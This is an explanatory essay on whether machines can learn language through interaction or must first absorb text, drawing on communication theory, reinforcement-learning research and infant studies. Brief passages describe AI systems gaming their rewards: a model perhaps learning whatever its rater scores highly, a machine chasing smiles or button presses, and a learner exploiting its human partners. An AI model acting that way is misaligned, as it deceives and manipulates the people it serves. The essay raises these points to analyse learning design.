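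In the abstract of the talk *A theory of goals*, Juba drew the strongest conclusion from this line of work, that the lack of a common language adds no inherent difficulty "in most cases of interest". That is fair as a claim about whether communication is possible, but it would be a poor guide to how long it takes, because the general method still works through a list of candidates.

The learner needs sensing if it has a single goal and must stop once it has reached it. If it reliably stops only after succeeding, its decision to stop is itself a safe test of success. The requirement weakens when the goal is an endless series of tasks and the learner may fail at any finite number of them. Goldreich and colleagues show that some learners can then succeed with a variety of partners and no meaningful feedback. Juba points out that this result depends heavily on the lax standard, which would allow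 a million failures. That standard doesn't suit someone who asks a machine to call an ambulance and needs it to succeed this time.

Goldreich and colleagues prove a theorem that is relevant to the machine whose user presses a button when she is satisfied. If a strong enough test is safe with every helpful partner, it must be safe with every partner, including deceptive ones. Some helpful partners behave arbitrarily badly until they receive the right sort of message, so a test that is safe with all of them must handle every kind of bad behaviour. Counting button presses is a perfect test if the machine's goal is to collect them, but an unsafe one if its goal is to tell the user something true.

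### Ways to cut the cost

The password argument shows that a learner can't be quick with every conceivable partner, but it could still be quick with more ordinary ones. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* (2011), studied the simplest exchanges, in which the learner receives a message, sends one reply and finds out whether the reply worked. They proved that communicating in this setting is the same problem as online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and tries to make few mistakes. Known algorithms for online learning therefore work for communication in this setting too. For example, if the right reply is "yes" whenever a weighted sum of the numbers in the message reaches some threshold, the learner can find a working rule after a number of mistakes that grows only polynomially with the length of the rule.

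Pass-or-fail feedback still works badly when there are many possible replies. In the simplest version of an example from Juba and Vempala, messages and replies are n bits long, and each bit of the right reply depends on whether a particular selection of bits in the message contains an odd or even number of ones. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" makes at least (2ⁿ − 1)/2 mistakes in the worst case, or about 524,000 for n = 20. If the learner is also told the position of one wrong bit after each mistake, it makes at most n² mistakes, or 400 for n = 20. This is because each correction gives it a new equation about the rule for that position, and n equations determine the rule for each of the n positions.

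The same thing happens with words. A builder might have 100 words for 100 kinds of stone, which an assistant has to match up. Specifying one of the possible dictionaries takes about 525 bits, so an assistant who could test only whole dictionaries would never finish. But if the builder shouts one word at a time and accepts or refuses each stone, the assistant makes at most 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 mistakes. At one a minute, that is about three and a half days of nonstop work. The second method is faster because the builder's reactions show which part of the guess was wrong.

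Shared expectations can also make learning more efficient. As Juba describes it, he and Sudan assumed that a partner's designer has a certain population of learners in mind and makes the partner work well with most of them. A learner that draws its ways of communicating from a similar population does roughly as well as a typical member, apart from a moderate constant factor and a penalty for any mismatch between the two populations. Juba and Vempala later proved a converse, that if no single set of expectations suits a whole class of partners, no learner can be efficient with all of them.

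Goldreich and colleagues therefore advise a learner to try the most likely interpretations first. If a learner gives the correct interpretation a probability of 1/1,000 and tries interpretations in order of probability, it will find the correct one within 1,000 trials, even if that interpretation takes 40 bits to write down. The two-million-year search is what a learner faces when it knows nothing about its partners. The theorems don't show how a machine would acquire good expectations about people, and defenders of pretraining can make their strongest argument on this point.

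### How people manage without an interpreter

Philosophers considered the problem of strangers without a common language before computer scientists did. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist with no interpreter living among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. He called her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". She can test this by saying "gavagai?" when rabbits are present and when they aren't, and seeing whether people agree. But the word might instead mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and those are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say.

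Juba accepts Quine's argument as a reason why nobody can learn a partner's entire code, but he treats the learner's goal as a way around the problem. A linguist who wants a rabbit for dinner gets the same dinner whichever translation they use. Quine might reply that this doesn't settle what the words mean. That seems a small loss for an AI that wants to talk with people, because the choice between two translations doesn't matter to listeners if it never changes the results for anybody.

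Quine noticed another difficulty, which should be a bigger problem for a machine. The linguist needs to know which sounds and gestures express agreement, and these differ between cultures. He suggested that she repeat people's statements back to them and see how they respond. Her test of success is therefore partly in the language she is trying to learn. Bob doesn't have this problem because his check is mathematical, and neither does the traveller in the shop, because she can see the cup. A machine would probably have to start with requests whose results it can observe, then use those to work out which responses mean yes and no.

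Donald Davidson's essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) points out that an interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker means nor what he believes. Somebody who says "gavagai" as a hare goes by may be using a word that covers hares, or he may be using a word for rabbits and have mistaken the hare for one. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right, especially about plain matters in front of them. This rules out in advance any dictionary in which "gavagai" means "crocodile" and the speakers are always wrong. In the terms of Goldreich and colleagues, charity moves the sensible candidates to the top of the list.

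Linguists learn languages this way in monolingual fieldwork. Kenneth Pike, an American linguist, used to demonstrate it on stage with a speaker of a language he didn't know. He held up leaves and sticks, listened to what the speaker said, and within an hour or so had worked out some vocabulary and the beginnings of a grammar. His success suggests that, with a human partner, people can work out a human language piece by piece, unlike a password. It is weaker evidence about a machine that starts from nothing, because Pike already spoke several languages, knew what grammars tend to look like, and saw the leaves and sticks in much the same way as his partner did.

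Juba and Sudan raise a similar doubt about Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for messages to other worlds. Lincos messages teach "equals" through many examples, such as five pulses, the new symbol and five more pulses. Freudenthal assumed a "humanlike" recipient who would work out the symbol's meaning from these examples. Juba and Sudan object that he never defined the assumption precisely or showed how many examples would be enough. A machine learning English would be in the recipient's position, and nobody knows beforehand how humanlike its guesses would be.

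### Where people depart from the assumptions

In some ways people are better partners than Alice. Juba and Sudan left all the work of understanding to Bob, and ended by asking whether a more active Alice would make a better method possible. A shopkeeper who hears "cap" from someone pointing at a cup will often hand it over and say the right word. By accepting the near miss and correcting it, the shopkeeper gives the learner far more information than a pass or fail would.

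A shopkeeper won't put up with a thousand attempts, though. The definition of a helpful partner requires that some learner could still succeed after any history of messages, but people get tired, take offence and walk away. Goldreich and colleagues show that being able to reset a partner can help, because earlier mistakes then do no lasting damage. A machine can't reset a shopkeeper, but it could move on to another who speaks the same language and hasn't seen its earlier mistakes. It could also talk to many people at once. With a million partners, the two-million-year search through 40 bits would take about two years. But a million is only about 2²⁰, so a search through 60 bits would again take two million years, and extra partners help much less than better guesses do.

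People also want things for themselves. Goldreich and colleagues allow for this in a version of the theory where each party has its own goal, and they mention a partner who expects compensation for helping. Such parties can overcome a misunderstanding only if their goals are compatible. A shopkeeper who wants to be paid will tolerate bad grammar from a customer with money. It's less clear what he would gain from helping a machine whose messages he can't understand.

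The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the learner can tell when it has succeeded. A machine can see whether it got the cup, but if its goal is to comfort someone or give good career advice, the result may take years to appear or may never be visible to it. The theory allows for delay, but the learner may make more errors as a result. Goldreich and colleagues describe a simple learner that gets feedback only after a long delay and can make as many errors as the number of rounds it waits. A nod or a word of thanks comes sooner, but people nod out of politeness when they haven't understood, so a nod is a viable but unsafe test of success.

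## The view that language must first be taken in from its speakers

A learner that tries the most likely interpretations first needs to know which ones are likely. Defenders of pretraining say it should learn this from a great deal of what speakers have said, before it tries to say anything itself. The word for a cup is a matter of convention. French speakers say "tasse", Spanish speakers say "taza", and a newcomer couldn't work out by reasoning alone which word the next person he meets will use. He has to learn such conventions from the people who follow them, and defenders of pretraining argue that text supplies them far faster than rewards do.

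### The odds against a random sentence

Suppose a machine has a list of 1,000 English words, without their meanings, and sends five at a time, which allows 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible strings. Suppose also that its partner would accept about a million of them, as would happen if any of 16 words would do at each position. A random attempt then succeeds once in a billion. At one attempt a second, the machine would wait about 32 years on average for its first reward, which would teach it only that one string was acceptable. A partner who accepted a thousand times as many strings would still reward only one attempt in a million.

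The machine also learns almost nothing while it waits. In the usual way of training language models by reward, the model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (spread of rewards in the group + a tiny constant)

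Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every reward is zero and so is the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made about 5.3 million attempts during its reinforcement learning. If those attempts had been random five-word strings, the chance that even one was acceptable would have been about 0.5%. The model did get rewards, because pretraining had made its attempts far from random. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of possible word sequences makes it "nearly impossible" to find rewards from scratch.

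### Bits from rewards and bits from text

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A yes-or-no reward therefore carries at most one bit per attempt, and it carries less when the result is predictable. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected information is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is a half, but about 0.00000003 bits when p is one in a billion, because the machine could have predicted the "no".

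Text supplies the correct next word at every step. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, compares the two methods in *bits per sample*, using the phrase "The sky is". In next-word prediction, an untrained model is shown that the next word is "blue" and adjusts towards it. With reward alone, it guesses "halcyon", then "serendipity", is told each time that the guess is wrong, and may go on for something like 100,000 guesses. For the machine with 1,000 words, seeing the right word provides about 10 bits if it had assigned every word the same probability. Seeing one acceptable five-word sentence then provides about 50 bits, more than a billion times the information expected from a random attempt.

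The gap narrows once a model is competent but remains large. John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), estimates that the standard reward methods yield about one bit per episode, meaning one complete attempt of any length. On that estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that pretraining yields about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving its one bit, and a model working on a long software task may write a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning offers a thousand to a million times less information for the same computing time.

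These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A lot of text is of little use, whereas knowing whether you succeeded always helps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this point to explain how reward training can greatly improve a language model within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Reward provides few bits, but they all concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. The essay still concludes that reward can't teach a language from scratch, because that takes too many bits.

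That conclusion may be right, but a beginner's low success rate is a better reason for it than the number of bits. The psychologists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, only about two and a half times the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A learner that succeeded half the time from the start, and wasted nothing, could in principle collect that much from yes-or-no answers. But a learner starting from nothing almost never succeeds, so it gets far less than one bit per attempt.

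### What language models prove

Language models are the best evidence that exposure works. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) calls them proofs of concept. The models start with no knowledge of language and learn to produce new sentences that are nearly always grammatical, which many linguists had thought impossible without an innate grammar. Their success doesn't rule out learning through conversation alone, so defenders of pretraining argue that exposure has to come first because random words are very unlikely to form a sentence.

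The way developers have divided computing between pretraining and feedback also favours learning by exposure. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported that pretraining the underlying model, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reinforcement learning from human ratings took 60, less than 2% as much. Yet raters preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model, which had already learned English in pretraining, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

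Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training compute. Ord describes a shift since about 2024 from scaling up pretraining to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the later training of its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Leading developers rarely publish such figures, so the share in the newest 2026 models is uncertain. But the extra reinforcement learning mostly trains models to reason, write software and carry out long tasks, and it still comes after the model has learned to write.

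### Whether reward adds abilities or brings them out

If reward could give a model abilities that pretraining hadn't, there would be more reason to think a model could learn language from reward too. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reward can add such abilities, mostly using mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in two, the model will seem to have learned to solve a problem that it could already solve.

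That is largely what they found. After 450 steps of reward training, the share of competition mathematics problems outside its training data that the model Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved with 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems that the models had solved, and most of these had at least one correct line of reasoning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) suggests that the score fell because learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. Distillation did extend what models could solve, but it trains a model to predict the written reasoning of a stronger one, so the model is taking in examples again.

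Whether an ability is "already present" is a matter of degree, though. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a solution given an astronomical number of attempts. For most people's purposes, a machine that answered sensibly once in 256 tries would not be able to hold a conversation, so making a rare success reliable is a real improvement even if it isn't a new ability.

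Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, cite a 2025 result that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model solves, and their own experiments give some support to both sides. Short training mostly taught a small model to lay out its answer in the form the grader required. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30% to 41%. But a related model's version without reward training solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model had seemed to get right only after that training. The longer run improved accuracy, which is weaker evidence of an extended range than solving problems the model could not solve before.

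Experiments on combining skills give more support to the idea that reward adds something. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and could combine steps in patterns they hadn't met. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised a model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. *OMEGA* (2025) reports weaker results, with accuracy staying near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. The successes matter because using a language largely involves putting known parts together, but a model still has to acquire those parts in some way.

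Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this directly by controlling everything their models had seen. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic stories that took two to ten steps to solve. Reward training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the models knew, let them solve more of the longer stories within 128 attempts, but reward training didn't let them solve more of the two-to-ten-step stories. Earlier studies may have disagreed because some tested problems that pretraining already covered and others tested problems just outside it.

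In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of a second kind of story, with a different setting and vocabulary. When these stories made up none of the data, or 0.1% of it, reward training failed to carry the models' skills over to them. At 1% it succeeded, even on the hardest problems. This is good evidence that reward training needs some prior exposure to build on, and that a small share can be enough. That share could still be a lot of text, as many as 100 million of the 10 billion tokens in the pretraining data.

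Cai and colleagues used far fewer demonstrations. They looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reward training. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reward training alone lowered it slightly. The demonstrations had brought some of the unsolved problems within the models' reach, so reward training could then build on them. A language learner might likewise need only a few examples of a construction before feedback became useful, although all of these models could already read their teacher's explanations.

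### Reward during pretraining

Some researchers have moved reward into pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a model reason before it predicts the next token and reward it when the prediction is right. *RLP* (2025) applies reward in the last phase of pretraining, based on how much the model's reasoning raised the probability of the actual next token. The method raised one small model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%.

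With these methods, reward can start before the end of training and needn't be sparse. They are still a form of exposure, because the right answer at each step is a word that a person wrote. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses reward for a small selection of tokens and ordinary prediction for the easy majority, from which the model gets its general grasp of language.

### Better guesses and fuller replies

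The simplest answer to the one-in-a-billion calculation is that no intelligent learner guesses at random. Suppose the partner rewards a good first word, then a good second word, and so on. If 16 of the 1,000 words will do at each position, the machine needs about 63 attempts per word on average, or a little over 300 for the sentence. Patel likewise recommends starting with easy tasks and making them harder as the learner improves, so that it always succeeds a fair part of the time.

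This removes the astronomical odds but gives the partner more work, since she must judge every fragment. The machine could spare her this work by copying what she says, as the Learner does in Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni's roadmap. Its guesses would then be good because they came from a speaker. For arbitrary conventions such as the word "cup", it's hard to see where else good guesses could come from. So this answer counters the claim that exposure must come before interaction, but accepts that a learner needs exposure.

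Defenders of interaction can also say that the one-bit limit leaves out corrections like the shopkeeper's. If the machine sends "cup want" and its partner replies "do you want the cup?", the reply contains a correct sentence, worth about 50 bits on the earlier count. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues point out that adults constantly give children such feedback, by nodding when they understand and asking for clarification when they don't. Schulman notes that the limit may apply only to the standard reward methods, and that a learner that also predicts what it will observe could get more information from each episode. The kitchen robot could do this by predicting what people will say.

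Such a learner would get far fewer words than a language model gets from text, but those words would be about what it had just tried to say. Gold's theorem suggests that hearing that something is wrong can settle questions that correct examples leave open. The disagreement is then mainly about whether those few relevant words can make up for the trillions the learner would not get from text. Researchers have begun to test this on small models with artificial teachers.

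Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues go further and argue that preference training already makes models' learning interactive, in an "idealized" form. In a preliminary experiment, they gave two OpenAI models sentence openings such as "The dog with the cats" and checked whether they continued with "is" or "are". People often choose "are" by mistake. On sentences of this type, the model without preference training chose correctly 97% of the time, and the model with it only 28%. Across nine types of sentence, the preference-trained model's pattern of successes and errors closely matched people's (a correlation of 0.86), while the other model's pattern was unrelated to people's.

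The comparison is weak evidence that a small amount of feedback might make a model's grammar worse and more human. OpenAI had built the preference-trained model on a newer base model, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. The raters also didn't converse with the model. They ranked finished replies, from which a model can learn which of its own sentences people like best but not what they would have said instead. And Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think the feedback amplified tendencies the model had already picked up from text.

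## The view that a learner needs a built-in interest in people

Nearly all babies learn to talk, even though they hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on and nobody rewards them for each good sentence. Developmental psychologists such as Jerome Bruner, Michael Tomasello and Eve Clark explain this partly by the interest babies already have in people. Long before babies know any words, they watch faces, follow other people's gaze, and try to get people to look at what interests them.

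Bruner studied games such as peekaboo, which mother and baby repeat until the baby knows what comes next and can take the mother's part. The baby then learns words as part of a routine she already understands. Tomasello emphasises joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know that they do. A baby who hears "cup" while she and her father are both looking at a cup has far fewer meanings to choose from than one who hears it from the next room. Ulf Liszkowski, Tomasello and others reported in 2004 that 12-month-olds who pointed at something tended to keep pointing unless an adult looked back and forth between the baby and the thing. The babies seemed to want the adult to look at it with them. Clark concentrates on conversation, where a child who wants to be understood has a reason to try again when an adult says "a what?".

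An innate interest in people is different from an innate grammar. Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that children are born knowing the forms a human language can take, which limits the grammars they have to consider. In a machine, such a grammar would be part of what the learner knows at the start, whereas an interest in people would be part of its reward. A learner could have one without the other, as dogs do, since they care a great deal about people but never learn grammar. Tomasello accepts that children have an innate interest in people but rejects the idea of an innate grammar.

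The success of language models counts against the need for an innate grammar but not against the need for a motive. A model needs no reason to attend to the sentences in its data because the training procedure runs it through all of them, but a baby can look away, so it needs some reason to pay attention.

### Live speakers and recordings

Between six and twelve months, babies get much worse at hearing differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours with foreign speakers could reverse this. The researchers randomly assigned 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes to hear either Mandarin or English. Over four weeks, each baby attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes, in which adults read to the babies and played with toys, making eye contact and using the babies'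 names. The researchers then taught each baby to turn its head when a repeated sound changed to another, and rewarded correct turns with a mechanical toy. The test sounds were two Mandarin consonants that English lacks.

The ten babies who completed the Mandarin programme scored 65.7%, and the eleven who completed the English one scored 56.7%. Guessing would give 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did about as well as babies of similar age who had grown up hearing the language in Taiwan.

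In a second experiment, other babies were played DVDs of the same Mandarin speakers and toys. Fifteen completed the sessions with picture and sound, and 13 with sound alone. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, although the DVDs contained more Mandarin than the live sessions, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000.

The babies may simply have paid less attention to a screen. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at 3.5 for live Mandarin, 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for the sound alone. Kuhl and colleagues point out that adding the picture raised attention but not learning. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because attention might help only above some threshold. They suggest that a live person helps partly by attracting a baby's attention and motivating her to learn, which is what the developmental view predicts.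 However, the groups were small, and telling two consonants apart is much simpler than talking.

Other evidence on whether children can learn from recordings is mixed. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English by television. But *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites experiments in which recordings restored babies' sensitivity to foreign faces and foreign musical rhythms, so the need for a live person may be specific to speech. In 2019, Mikhail Kissine and colleagues described autistic children in Tunisia who used Modern Standard Arabic, which nobody there speaks at home and which the children had probably learned from television. If so, at least some children can learn a good deal of a language without a conversational partner.

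### Replies to babbling

A DVD can't reply to a baby, and replies seem to matter a lot. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) asked mothers of babies aged nine and a half months to speak to them just after they babbled or at unrelated times. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers said a clear vowel and others said a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who heard well-timed vowels began to make more such vowels, and those who heard well-timed words made more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. Speech at unrelated times had no such effect. The babies copied the pattern of their mothers' speech rather than the particular sounds, so one who heard "doggy" might answer "baba".

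Babies' babbling can improve even when they have nothing to copy. Science News' *Babble Rousers* reported an experiment by Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West in which mothers responded to their eight-month-olds with touches and smiles. When these came just after the baby had babbled, the babbling became more complex and speechlike. This looks like learning from reward alone, with touches and smiles as the reward, though the babies were only making more use of sounds they were able to make. That is much easier than finding an English sentence by chance.

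Babbling also changes what adults do. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes a feedback loop in which adults reply more often to speechlike sounds, and babies then make more of them. Elmlinger, Schwade and Goldstein (2019), in *The ecology of prelinguistic vocal learning*, found that parents used shorter utterances and a less varied vocabulary when responding to babbling than at other times. A baby who babbles therefore hears speech that is easier to learn from, even though nobody has planned it that way.

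These experiments leave open whether babies are interested in people as such or in anything that responds to them. In *Did I just do that?*, 30 babies of six and a half months played with an app that rewarded their sounds with something to look at, while 30 others saw a similar display that did not respond to their sounds. The first group learned the connection within five minutes. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment in which either a stranger or a toy car responded to babies' babbling for ten minutes and then stopped. The babies whose car had responded then babbled the most. Kuhl and colleagues mention young zebra finches that learned songs from recordings when the birds could press a key to play them.

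A general interest in responsive things would lead a baby in a nursery to people, because few other things there respond as much. A machine with the same interest might be drawn to a light switch more than to people.

### Being understood as a reward

Something in the baby has to turn a smile into a reward, since a smile isn't itself a number. Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, propose that children infer a reward from how caregivers respond to their utterances, since caregivers engage more when they have understood. To model this, they pretrained a tiny language model on about 725,000 words that North American parents had said to babies under a year old. The model then conversed with Google's Gemini, which played the parent. Gemini also rated each of the child model's utterances from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, and these ratings were the reward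 for reinforcement learning.

The ratings rose slowly, by about three points per thousand rounds of training, and the model's utterances became more like those of real 20-month-olds. Its grammar didn't improve. In a test of whether it could put the right ending on an invented word, as in "one wug, two wugs", it passed on 5 of 11 items before the conversations and 4 afterwards. This isn't surprising, because Gemini's instructions allowed an ungrammatical utterance such as "want cup" to score well if its meaning was clear.

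Xu and colleagues used Gemini's ratings both to train the model and to measure its improvement, so the model may partly have learned to produce whatever Gemini rates highly. However, GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings to a sample of the utterances (a correlation of 0.57). A more important limitation for the question of motive is that the model didn't have to infer anything from its parent's behaviour. It received the score whether or not it had any interest in the parent, whereas a real child has to watch her parent's face to find out how she did.

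### Correction and overheard speech

A child who is rewarded only for being understood may have little reason to improve her grammar. Researchers have long disagreed about whether parents correct it. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that the parents of three American children responded much more to the truth of what the children said than to its grammar. When one girl said of her mother "he a girl", her mother agreed. Many linguists concluded that children get no useful correction. Together with Gold's proof that a learner can't identify some classes of languages from correct examples alone, that conclusion seemed to show that much of grammar must be innate.

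Later researchers found subtler corrections. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) studied five children learning English or French and found that adults often restated a child's faulty sentence correctly, usually to check what the child meant. If a child says "I falled", her father may ask "you fell?". But parents also repeat correct sentences, and Gary Marcus had argued in 1993 that such responses are so unreliable that a child might have to say the same bad sentence about 85 times to be confident it was wrong. His estimate treats the parent's response as an unreliable yes or no. But the father's question also gives the child the right word, if she is listening and assumes he is trying to say what she meant.

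Some children get very little conversation of this kind. In many cultures, though not all, adults speak to babies in a special way (Golinkoff 2015). In 2020 Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson analysed day-long recordings of ten children aged three or under in a Tseltal Maya village in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to them for less than four minutes an hour on average. Yet the children started to babble, say words and combine them at about the same ages as Western children.

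A study of ten children that measured a few coarse milestones can't rule out differences in vocabulary or grammar. But the result is good evidence against the idea that a child needs a devoted tutor, and so against the importance Bruner gave to adult support. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a child needs a built-in interest in people. A child whom people seldom address must learn largely by watching and overhearing them, and an interest in people gives her a reason to do so. Overhearing may work in a Tseltal village when a DVD failed in Kuhl's laboratory because the villagers are doing things that matter to the child. But she also overhears them for years, and five hours of DVD can't show what years of it would do.

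### A language without a model to copy

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua grew up in hearing families, with little contact with one another and no sign language. Then the government opened schools in Managua that brought hundreds of deaf children together. Their teachers tried, with little success, to teach them to lip-read and speak Spanish, but the children signed to one another in the playground and on the buses. They began with the gestures each had used at home and within a few years had a shared system of signs. Younger children who joined them made the system more regular, and it became a full language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

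Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek traced one of these changes in a 2004 study. They asked ten signers from each of three successive age groups to describe events such as something rolling down a hill. Hearing people usually show this with a single gesture, circling a hand as it descends. The older signers often did the same, but the younger ones more often made one sign for rolling and then another for descending. They had divided the event into parts that they could combine with other signs, although nobody had shown them a language that did this.

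The children therefore created a grammar without having one to copy, which exposure can't explain. They did have their home gestures and the gestures they saw hearing people use. They also had each other's company every day for years, and younger children joined them and learned the signs at an age when people learn languages easily. They may also have been born with an innate grammar, an innate interest in other people, or both. We can't tell which from this case, because every child had whatever people are born with. Company does seem to matter, since deaf children who grow up without other signers usually develop only a limited system of gestures. The children's language wasn't Spanish, so the case is better evidence that interaction can produce a new language than that it can produce the language spoken around the learner.

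### Byrnes and Viteri on raising an AI

Nicaraguan Sign Language came up in a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argued that a sufficiently capable AI's training data and procedure matter more than what it is made of, and that an AI given a childhood that was human in all the relevant ways would turn out less alien than most people who work on AI safety expect.

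Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that a human-like childhood requires a suitable child. A rock raised by a loving family just sits there. Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI and not a rock, so Byrnes suggested a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. This AI has a loving family, but it will learn only which chess positions are good. Children play with other children because they have a drive to play. To give an AI a human-like childhood, a programmer would have to build in such a drive, which would supply some of the nature that Viteri wanted to play down.

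In an example from Byrnes, an AI learns to predict what will happen next in a video of family life. It will learn to say "I'm hungry" when people would say it. If its designers add an internal hunger signal, it will learn to ignore the signal, which doesn't help it predict the video. It could become very good at predicting when people say "I'm hungry" without ever using the words to get food.

Elsewhere on the forum, Byrnes has objected to the idea that parents train their children. He argues that evolution supplies the reward function in a child's brain, and that parents and friends are part of the environment in which the child learns to satisfy it. He imagines a program that learns Go by playing against hired people, with winning as its only reward. The program learns to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, so their play affects what it learns, but it doesn't imitate them or try to do what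 they want. A machine could likewise exploit its human partners if its reward depended on them but didn't include any concern for them.

Viteri conceded that a programmer has to build something in, but thought it could be "light-handed". In his sketch, several language models exchange messages while each learns to predict text. If a model communicates honestly and efficiently, others will share information with it that improves its predictions. This gives it a reason to communicate even though nobody has programmed it to like company. Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot had the same sort of reason. However, honesty benefits a model in such a group only if the others can detect dishonesty.

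Byrnes then asked whether models that had never met any human language could invent a grammatical one, as the Nicaraguan children did. Viteri conjectured that they could if they first trained on hard puzzles with easily checked answers and then had channels to communicate through. The puzzle training would still have given the models some preparation.

Byrnes made the stronger case that a learner needs a drive, because Viteri's models have one too. Viteri chose to give them a drive to predict. But Viteri could still be right that a simple drive is enough and that designers needn't copy the one evolution gave to children.

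### Choosing the drive

A baby can get milk by crying, and her first attempts at words get her little more. If food and comfort were her only rewards, she would be like the kitchen robot that does slightly worse with a dozen words than with none. An interest in people solves this problem by making each exchange rewarding long before speech is useful. This is the most convincing reason to build such an interest into a machine. A learner may not strictly need it, since locked cupboards could also make a few words useful, but without it somebody has to arrange the world so that even clumsy speech is rewarded.

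Better prediction wouldn't give a learner a motive to communicate. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, describes a woman at a conference who sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and then gestures across the crowd. The colleague understands where to register without either of them speaking. Chater argues that communication means getting a message across in a particular situation, and that large language models don't try to communicate at all. He was writing mainly about GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text.

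Someone therefore has to choose what a machine will find rewarding, and nobody understands the human drive well enough to copy it. Smiles are easy to measure, but rewarding them would teach the machine to make people smile, not necessarily to communicate. If any response earned a reward, the machine could keep flicking a light switch, because the light responds too. Designers could reward it for being understood, as Xu and colleagues did, but they would need a reliable way to measure that, and the machine may never progress beyond "want cup" if that is enough to be understood. Artificial curiosity, a reward for learning something new, would draw the machine to people only while it could still learn from them. Xu and colleagues suggest that future models should have needs of their own, because a child who asks for water usually wants to be understood in order to get the water.

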